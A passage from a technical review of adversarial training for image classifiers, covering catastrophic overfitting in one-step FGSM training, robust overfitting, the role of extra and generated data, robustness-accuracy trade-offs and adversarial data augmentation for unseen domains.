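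The forecast deserves less confidence than the record because it extends a curve by nine orders of magnitude, from one family of networks on one dataset of tiny images, and assumes the training methods of 2024. The dependence on generated data has lasted. In April 2026, Pan and Yao still cited the study as an example of leading models training on hundreds of millions of generated images. They barred such data from their benchmark because it makes it hard to tell whether an improvement comes from a better training method or a bigger budget.

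## Why can training with a one-step search suddenly fail?

A network trained with a one-step search can become fairly robust over many epochs and then lose nearly all of that robustness within about a hundred weight updates. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. It is easy to miss because the network's accuracy on clean images and against the training attack usually improves while it happens, but testing with a sufficiently strong multi-step attack reveals it.

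### What the training log records

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0-to-255 scale. Around epoch 23, its accuracy on test images under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. One-step training logs normally include accuracy only on the examples found by the one-step search, so the collapse would look like the best epoch of the run.

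The simplest safeguard is to run a stronger attack periodically during training. In *Fast is better than free*, a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch at the end of each epoch was enough to detect the failure. Stopping training at that point gave a network with 38.9% robust accuracy, while the full run ended at zero. But with less training, clean accuracy was 71.1% instead of 85.2%.

A collapsed network rarely recovers by itself. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a few batches of PGD training can restore it. In that paper, a network trained with plain FGSM collapsed several times, recovered each time after a brief switch to PGD, and was still robust at the end of training.

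### How the step comes to miss

FGSM relies on the loss rising in a nearly straight line from the image to the edge of the box. Suppose instead that after a distance $t$ along the step, the loss has risen by $t - t^2/8$. The rise peaks at 2 when $t = 4$ and falls back to zero at $t = 8$. A full step of 8 lands on a point where the loss is no higher than at the original image, and training on that point does nothing to lower the peak at $t = 4$.

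Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found this shape in cross-sections of a network's decision regions. After the collapse, a new boundary appeared along the FGSM direction, and small steps fooled the network more often than full ones. *SORA* calls the pattern epsilon overfitting. In a network trained with steps of 8, accuracy stayed high for steps of 6 but dropped sharply for steps of 2.

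Once the altered images are harmless, the network is in effect training on clean data, which would explain why clean accuracy rises. Altered images that fool the network still exist, but the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to them. This is called gradient masking, and it can also make weak multi-step attacks fail. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, attacked a collapsing network with three steps of size 2 and measured robust accuracy rising to 86%, while a ten-step attack broke the same network.

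One-step training can also fail for a reason other than curvature. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest class boundary and moves about that far. This training also collapsed, but no new boundary appeared. Instead, the steps shrank until they were too small to have much effect.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature by comparing the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the box around it:

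$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the loss is linear, it is 1 everywhere. In the run described above, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Alignment starts high in a newly initialised network, which helps explain why FGSM works early in training.

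The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise. Setting it to zero brought alignment back from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find any such filter in deep networks.

They also had a new explanation for why a random start helps. It shortens the total change, because some pixels start on one side and move back towards the middle. The average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7 instead of 8, and training with plain steps of 7 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for random starts. The earlier explanation was that random starts produce more varied training points, whereas FGSM alone always lands on a corner of the box. To test this, they trained with ten-step PGD but moved every result to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against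 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the variety was unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, random starts raised the largest workable $\epsilon$ from 6 to 9, but robust accuracy was zero at 10.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to one minus the alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every $\epsilon$ up to 16. However, the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, so training took about three times as long as with FGSM. Several newer one-step methods are faster and more robust, so GradAlign is now mainly of historical interest, but its measure of curvature is still used.

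A two-step attack can give a similar warning. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) used an attack that produces a weighted average of corners of the box of allowed perturbations, each chosen by the gradient's signs at one step. If the signs never change, the average is a corner. If half the signs flip between two equally weighted steps, the average's Euclidean length falls to 71% of the maximum. The lengths shrank during a collapse even though this attack fooled the network only 16% of the time.

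### The collapse in steps of 100 batches

All of this describes the loss as a function of the input. Pan's study looks at where the weights go. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved two versions every 100 batches: the current weights and their running average. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Across the 100 batches in which it happened, the current weights changed as follows:

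| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between one-step and ten-step attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The running average of the weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout, partly because each update gives the new weights a share of only 0.0005, so 100 batches contribute about 5% of the average. In longer records from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average collapsed in 4 of 11 CIFAR-10 runs, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did. It also collapsed in all nine of the CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could check.

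Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, measuring robust accuracy and the training loss along the way and recomputing the training attack at each point. For the pairs saved after the collapse, robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value, mostly in the last part of the path. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that this movement barely changes the training loss, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to reverse it, and the weights drift because of noise from the random batches.

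The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% figure makes it sound. The training procedure uses label smoothing, which under the usual definition sets the target probability to 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. A perfect fit then has a loss of 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a band of 7.5% either side of 1.8 covers 0.27, almost a third of the distance between those two values. The contrast with the fall in robustness is still large.

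More frequent checkpoints showed that the drop took about 75 batches. Over the preceding 200–300 batches, the agreement between the one-step direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32. This gave some warning, but the decline was too fast for a check once per epoch to catch reliably. The order in which images failed was also partly predictable. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be ones that the network had classified by a narrow margin before the drop. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

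### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with their average, which stays robust for a while. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images and resets the weights if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below.

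The reset works with a one-step method that trains on clean images and penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed, ending at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. All four runs with resets avoided collapse and averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging.

The four successful runs are limited evidence that resets caused the improvement, because only one of them triggered any. One of the two seeds that had collapsed without the safeguard succeeded with it but never triggered a reset, so something else must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that small changes to the program can alter which runs collapse, and that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

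Most of the evidence comes from the remaining seed, which has good controls. That run reached 50.61% with the 8-point threshold. With a 10-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no detector, gave 49.99%. The safeguard also can't detect some collapses. In one run, robust accuracy fell on the test set but stayed high on the held-out images.

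Resets don't fix plain FGSM training. The averaged weights are robust when the program copies them back, but training soon pushes the weights in the same direction again, and the average gradually follows. Without a limit on resets, the program made 68 in 100 epochs. With a limit, the final network scored 38.34%, about the same as plain FGSM training with weight averaging and no resets. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in plain FGSM's drift that the score penalties remove.

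### A learned trigger

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM perturbations come to work like the triggers in a backdoor attack. In such an attack, somebody adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to associate it with a chosen class. FGSM perturbations also carry information about the class, as in label leaking. Zhao and colleagues think the network develops a separate pathway that uses this information, and then classifies FGSM images correctly without robust features.

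They tested this on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 16$, where random-start FGSM reliably collapses. When they penalised whatever the perturbations for each class had in common, the collapse did not occur, and the network finished with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero. They also used a standard treatment for backdoors, ordinary training on clean images. One epoch of it after a collapse made FGSM training stable again, though they report that collapses tend to recur.

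The collapsed networks also had a few weights far larger than the others in their layer. A penalty on these outliers kept all three runs stable, with a final score of 15.7%, but ordinary weight decay did not. In the same comparison, all three GradAlign runs collapsed, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found GradAlign stable at this $\epsilon$, so the training settings probably matter a lot.

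Some measurements fit the trigger account poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations were distinct by class in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one, whereas a strong class signal should have made them easy to sort after the collapse. They infer that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. FGSM perturbations within a class were also less alike than PGD perturbations, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. The fact that a penalty prevents the collapse doesn't prove that triggers caused it, because the penalty also changes how the loss depends on the input.

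*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) adds a simple pattern to each image that depends only on the image's class, and finds that training then collapses at a smaller $\epsilon$ than usual. An easy clue to the label can therefore trigger the failure. But this clue is in the images themselves, so the experiment doesn't establish that FGSM perturbations supply one. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that it previously used for more than one class.

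### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA treats the failure as a badly chosen step length. Let $g$ be the input gradient at the start of the search, $p$ its signs, and $g'$ the gradient after a step of size $\alpha$ along $p$. The slope of the loss along the step is $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p^\top g'$ at the end. If the loss is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero at

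$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^\top g'/\|g\|_1}$$

In the example above, the slope is 1 at the start and $-1$ after a step of 8, so the formula gives $8/2 = 4$, exactly where the peak is. If the slope doesn't fall, there is no peak ahead, and the search takes the longest step allowed.

Training already computes both gradients. SORA smooths the slope ratio over recent batches and uses the smoothed value for the next batch. In practice it replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a fixed 0.02, about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and caps the result at $2\epsilon$. Each pixel then gets a random step between zero and this capped value.

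The cosine between $g$ and $g'$ can also be used to detect the failure early. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to drop near batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged near batch 3,825. GradAlign's measure dropped at about the same time but requires computing an additional gradient.

The best results come from PathMNIST, a set of small medical images on which other one-step methods often fail:

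| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM (FGSM with stronger noise) | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |

Removing the adaptive step here cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between pixels hardly changed it. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA chose the longest step almost all the time, so something other than adaptation must have kept the loss surface smooth there, perhaps the random step sizes.

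### Telling the explanations apart

In all of these accounts, the one-step search stops finding damaging points while multi-step attacks still find them. The accounts differ on why the weights move into that state. Pan describes drift that hardly affects the training loss. If the network is instead learning a trigger, or fitting one particular step length, then the change lowers the training loss.

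For plain FGSM, the evidence suggests that the collapse is rewarded with a lower training loss. Accuracy on FGSM images doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, which would be hard to explain if the collapse didn't affect the loss. Pan's three runs collapsed within about three epochs of one another, and Pan attributes the failed resets to a persistent bias. Pure drift may better describe the method with score penalties, but Pan measured the flat path on plain FGSM.

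A direct test would be to restart training many times from the last checkpoint before the failure, each time with the batches in a different random order. If noise moves the weights, the displacements should point in different directions, and the size of their average over $k$ runs should shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$. If the weights move because the change lowers the training loss, the displacements should share a direction, and the size of their average should level off above zero.

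One way to test the trigger explanation against curvature alone is to add the FGSM perturbation for a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog. If the perturbation works as a trigger, a collapsed network should tend to predict "cat", but a healthy network should not. If the loss surface has merely curved around each image's own step, there is no particular reason for the cat perturbation to push the prediction towards "cat". Recovery after clean training can't distinguish the two explanations, because a network that no longer has to keep the loss low at the end of each FGSM step might lose both the curvature and the trigger.

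The two 2026 studies also differ on where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlier weights form most of the separate pathway. When Pan restored the 20% of the network's weight tensors that had changed most, robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, which suggests that the damage is widespread. But Pan restored whole tensors, chosen only by how much they had changed. A more direct test of the pathway idea would restore only the outlier weights in the same checkpoints and compare the result with restoring an equal number of ordinary weights from the same layers.

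## Does robustness learned on training points carry over to new ones?

Training with a multi-step search usually avoids the sudden collapse of one-step training, but it has a slower problem called robust overfitting. Late in training, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Robey and colleagues' margin-based training largely avoided this.

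### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test set, measured under ten-step PGD, throughout training. They lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction. The loss on attacked training images kept falling after that, but robust test accuracy fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

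They found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet:

| Dataset | Max-norm limit (0-to-255 scale) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result comes from continuing to train a published network, and the network's final accuracy varied by about nine points over the last epochs. Under the Euclidean norm, the decline was smaller on CIFAR-10 (2.7 points) but larger on ImageNet (31.8 points). Networks trained with TRADES or random-start FGSM also overfitted. Wider networks reached higher peak robustness, but networks of every width lost robustness late in training. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the decline smoother but didn't prevent it, and it also reduced peak robustness.

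In ordinary training, by contrast, running for longer rarely harms test accuracy.

### Stopping early and averaging the weights

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from before the decline. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on those, because choosing by test accuracy would leak information about the test set. A ResNet-18 selected this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there.

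Standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Final robust accuracy was 44.8% with the best weight decay setting, 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out a square of each image), and 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels).

Early stopping also explains much of TRADES's apparent lead over plain PGD training. The published robust accuracy of 56.6% for TRADES came from a checkpoint near the peak, and when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture under the same attack.

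Averaging the weights during training also helps. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it improved PGD training by six points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. These gains come on top of early stopping, because the benchmark selects checkpoints on held-out images, but they may overstate what averaging adds to a well-timed stop. Without averaging, the benchmark's CIFAR-10 network scored 48.4% under ten-step PGD, well below the 53.1% that Rice and colleagues got from a similar network, perhaps because the benchmark lowers the learning rate smoothly. With averaging, it scored 55.1%, only two points above Rice and colleagues' result.

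The cause of robust overfitting is still unsettled. *On robust overfitting* (2023) looks for the cause in the distribution of altered images, which training creates and which shifts as the weights change. Some work it cites links robustness on new data to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and other work attributes the overfitting to activation functions with high curvature. Weight averaging helps, which fits the flat-minimum explanation because averaged weights tend to lie in flatter regions, but averaging could also help just by reducing noise.

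A shortage of data is probably part of the cause. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and used an ordinary classifier to guess their labels. The extra data, combined with early stopping, raised robust accuracy to 59.8%. No other method they tried clearly improved on early stopping alone. Robust accuracy still fluctuated by several points late in training, but they saw no severe overfitting.

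### Why robustness can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) started from a similar observation. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%, so its ability to recognise images carried over to new ones much better than its robustness did.

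To explain the gap, they analysed a simple model of data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers with Euclidean length $\sqrt d$, and $z$ is independent Gaussian noise. A simple learner averages $y_i x_i$ over its $n$ training examples to get weights $w$, then predicts the sign of $w^\top x$.

Suppose an input has a million numbers, each entry of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 15. Each number is only weakly related to the label, but together they are enough to predict it accurately. With weights from one training example, the score for the correct label averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 225,000, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one input in 100,000.

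An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.25 can push every number against its weight. The weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 12, so the attack lowers the score by $0.25 \times 12 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 3{,}000{,}000$ and practically every prediction is wrong. Averaging 16 training examples reduces the noise in the weights to a quarter and their average absolute value to 3.1. The attack then lowers the score by about 774,000. The remaining 226,000 is nearly four standard deviations above zero, so only about one prediction in 20,000 fails under attack.

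Schmidt and colleagues prove that when the noise grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, but this learner needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples for 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack, however much computation it uses. At a fixed $\epsilon$, inputs with a hundred times as many dimensions therefore require roughly ten times as many examples for robust accuracy.

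The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input number is $+1$ or $-1$, and each is $+1$ slightly more often in one class than in the other. Linear classifiers again need far more data for robustness, but rounding each number to $+1$ or $-1$ before classifying removes the attack completely if $\epsilon$ is below 1. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. This may be why researchers made progress on MNIST so much earlier than on CIFAR-10.

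### More images, real and generated

Unlabelled data can meet much of this need. In the million-number example, the classifier learned from one labelled example would almost certainly label the other 15 correctly, so those 15 wouldn't need labels. The half-million extra photographs worked the same way. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, lists an early network trained with unlabelled images at 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

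Researchers then turned to artificial images. Zhao and colleagues describe how Gowal and colleagues generated extra training data with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps, and how Wang and colleagues gained more from better diffusion models. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare CIFAR-10 results with different amounts of such data:

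| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |

The networks and training lengths differ, so the generated images don't account for the whole improvement. But with one million images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points.

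It is puzzling that generated images help so much, because this diffusion model learned only from the original training images. Huang and colleagues doubt that the main factor is image quality, which many people have credited, and point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

They also used the diffusion model without generating images. While the classifier trains on attacked images, a penalty pulls its internal features towards those that the diffusion model computes for the same images. With no generated data, this raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The benefit seems to depend on the diffusion model having learned to generate images. When they instead took the target features from a network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with one million generated images was 62.62%, compared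 with 63.35% without the penalty.

Generated images also help on ImageNet. Adding four million of them raised the AutoAttack accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, from 49.40% to 54.34%, and the feature penalty raised it further, to 56.42%.

### The current records

*VanillaBench* collected the RobustBench records in July 2026. The newest models on the leaderboard were still from 2024:

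| Test set | Perturbation set | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Max norm, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | Max norm, 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified existing networks after adversarial training. For the first record, the modification added 1.6 points to the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, which was trained almost entirely on generated images. The ImageNet network scored 59.56% before modification. Extra data is less common on the ImageNet leaderboard, where 29 of the 30 robust models use none.

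The modification acts just before each activation function. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the training set, then replaces any value within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean with the mean. Values farther away are left unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but that an attacker can exploit them.

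The gain on CIFAR-10 calls for more caution than the original network's accuracy. The gradient is zero wherever the modification replaces a value with a constant, so part of the gain could come from gradient masking. AutoAttack partly guards against this because one of its attacks uses no gradients. A further check would be to attack the network using gradients from a smooth approximation of the modification.

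### Do generated images inflate the scores?

Pan and Yao warn that very large generated datasets can blur the boundary between training and test data and make robustness estimates too optimistic. They cite *Rethinking RobustBench*, a 2025 study by Pan, Tang and colleagues, which investigates whether generated images that closely resemble test images give a model an unfair information advantage.

If this happens, a high score would partly measure how closely the training set covers these 10,000 test images. The bias could affect robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, because resisting an attack requires correct predictions in a whole region around the image. But Pan and Yao don't measure the size of the effect. Generated images that better cover the natural variety of cats and lorries should also improve robustness on new photographs.

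One could test which explanation is right by replacing the generated images closest to the test set with an equal number of others and training again. If robust accuracy fell on the test set but not on newly collected photographs, that would be strong evidence that the original test accuracy was inflated. In that case, the records would still rank attacks on the same network, but comparisons between networks trained on different amounts of generated data would be less reliable.

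### Does robustness have to reduce clean accuracy?

Robust networks still make more errors than standard networks on ordinary images. In the *VanillaBench* comparisons that match the architecture exactly, robust models lose an average of 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the max norm, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 drop is 4.0 points for the Euclidean limit of 0.5.

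*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that some loss is unavoidable. Its constructed dataset has one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, suppose the strong feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of $+0.03$ or $-0.03$, depending on the label, and noise with standard deviation 1.

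Averaging the weak features gives 99.9% clean accuracy. But an attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

On this dataset, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Consider a positive example whose strong feature is correct and whose weak features the attacker has reversed. It looks identical to an unaltered negative example whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets the unaltered example right must get the attacked one wrong. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%.

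In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues objected to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same prediction throughout the perturbation set, even where the correct label changes. In the example above, a typical attacked input is over a million times more likely to belong to the opposite class under the distribution that generated the data, yet predicting that class counts as an error under this definition. If the classifier is instead judged by the most probable label at the altered input, averaging the weak features does well both before and after the attack.

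This objection works well for the constructed dataset but only partly for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best network misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, but the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged unclear make up only about 7% of the test set.

Limited data can also cause a trade-off where none needs to exist. In the million-number example of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier that knew $\mu$ exactly would be almost perfect on both clean and attacked inputs. Results on real images give this some support. The generated data in the table above raised both clean and robust accuracy, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that more training examples reduced both clean and robust errors in an adversarially trained transformer, although the perturbations were small. Better data may shrink the remaining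 gap further, but *VanillaBench* still finds a gap in the newest models on the leaderboard.

### When adversarial training makes robustness worse

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy so much that robust accuracy falls too. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier with fewer examples than dimensions. In their data, the sign of the first number in each input determines the class, and the other numbers are noise. The attacker can change only the first number, and never enough to reverse its sign, so a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists.

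Suppose the first number is $+6$ or $-6$, and there are 50 training examples with about 1,000 noise numbers of standard deviation 1. With so few examples, some combination of the noise numbers also separates the classes in the training set, by a margin of about 4.5. The classifier that separates the training examples most widely uses both clues, with weights in the ratio

$$\text{signal} : \text{noise} = (12 - 2\epsilon) : 9$$

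where $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack used in training. Adversarial training makes the first number look less useful, so the classifier relies more on accidental patterns in the noise. With a test attack of 4.5, which reduces the first number from 6 to 1.5, the formula gives:

| Training | Weight ratio | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 : 9 | Almost 0% | 2.3% |
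| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 4.5$ | 3 : 9 | 2.3% | 31% |

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in photographs. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds while an attacker changed the lighting on the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training made the networks slightly less sensitive to the lighting but caused many more errors on unaltered images, so robust accuracy fell. With enough images, adversarial training helped as usual. An earlier version of the study, *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), reports the same effect on subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker covers a 2-by-2 block of pixels.

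These attacks all remove information about the object itself, whereas the usual max-norm attacks spread small changes over the whole image, so the result doesn't imply that adversarial training fails with small datasets in general. It does show that someone with few images should measure an ordinary model's robust accuracy for comparison, instead of assuming it is near zero as robustness studies often do.

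### Attacks outside the training set

Even with plenty of data, training covers only the chosen perturbation set. Clarysse and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues' finding that errors rise sharply when the test attack is larger than the training attack. The million-number example shows one reason for this. The classifier trained on 16 examples is right almost every time at $\epsilon = 0.25$, but only about 7% of the time at 0.35. The scores of different inputs are close together, so a slightly larger attack pushes most of them below zero.

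Changing the norm also exposes new weaknesses. Each norm's limit allows changes that the other excludes. On CIFAR-10, a max-norm limit of 8/255 allows a total Euclidean change of up to 1.74, far above the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5. But the Euclidean limit lets a single colour value change by half its range, 16 times as much as the max-norm limit allows.

Huang and colleagues tested networks trained only against max-norm attacks under both limits:

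| CIFAR-10 network and generated data | Max norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, none | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| Vision transformer, 50 million | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| Same, with diffusion features | 72.03% | 73.68% |

Much of the robustness carries over, but even the best of these networks scores below the 76.36% average of the 20 models on RobustBench's Euclidean leaderboard, and far below its record of 87.28%. Raising accuracy under one norm doesn't always raise it under the other. Between the second and third rows, accuracy rises by 3.4 points under the max norm and falls by half a point under the Euclidean norm. On ImageNet, adding generated images to a vision transformer's training raised its max-norm accuracy from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowered its accuracy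 under a Euclidean limit of 2 from 53.26% to 50.75%.

A trainer who expects several kinds of attack can search all their perturbation sets during training. The simplest method searches each set separately, then trains on either the example with the highest loss or the average loss over the examples found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* instead uses a single search that tries the best move for each norm at every ascent step and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

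That paper used three perturbation sets on CIFAR-10: a max-norm limit of 0.03, a Euclidean limit of 0.5, and a limit of 12 on the sum of absolute changes. Its network classified 47.0% of test images correctly under all three kinds of attack, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. These figures date from 2019 and probably overstate robustness to current attacks. The trainer still has to specify the perturbation sets in advance, and the objective doesn't protect the model against kinds of change outside all of them.

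## Can worst-case points prepare a model for unseen kinds of data?

The perturbation sets in the previous section contain small changes to familiar images. In use, a model may also receive images of another kind, such as sketches when it has trained only on photographs. Researchers call each kind of data a domain. Single-domain generalisation means training on one domain in the hope of doing well on others. It is hard because the trainer has no examples from the other domains. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) tried to make substitutes for those examples by gradient ascent in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*. Their method is usually known as ADA.

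### A dataset that grows

ADA uses the penalised search of Sinha and colleagues, but it runs the search only occasionally and keeps what it finds:

```
dataset = the n original examples
repeat K times:
    take T_min descent steps on the weights, using the dataset
    draw n examples (x0, y) at random from the dataset
    for each one:
        x = x0
        repeat T_max times:
            x = x + eta * input gradient of
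                    [loss(x, y) - gamma * cost(x, x0)]
        add (x, y) to the dataset
train the weights on the whole dataset
```

In the digit experiments, n was 10,000, T_min was 100, T_max was 15 and eta was 1. Three rounds therefore turn 10,000 examples into 40,000. They need 450,000 input gradients, the same number as three epochs of adversarial training with a 15-step search. Later rounds can sample images that an earlier round altered, so a point can drift far from its original even if each round moves it only a little.

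The drawback is that the stored points go stale as the weights change.

### Measuring distance inside the network

Sinha and colleagues measured the cost of a move in pixels. Under that cost, brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.3 costs $\tfrac12 \times 784 \times 0.09 = 35.3$, although the digit is as legible as before. Volpi and colleagues wanted such changes to be cheap. They write $g(x)$ for the output of the network's last hidden layer, its features, and use

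$$c(x, x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g(x) - g(x_0)\|_2^2$$

If the learned features respond only to the contrast between pen strokes and background, brightening the whole digit image doesn't change them, so a penalty on feature distance is zero. Volpi and colleagues cite evidence that distances between learned features often match differences in meaning. In their digit experiments, penalizing feature distance gave better accuracy on unseen domains than penalizing pixel distance.

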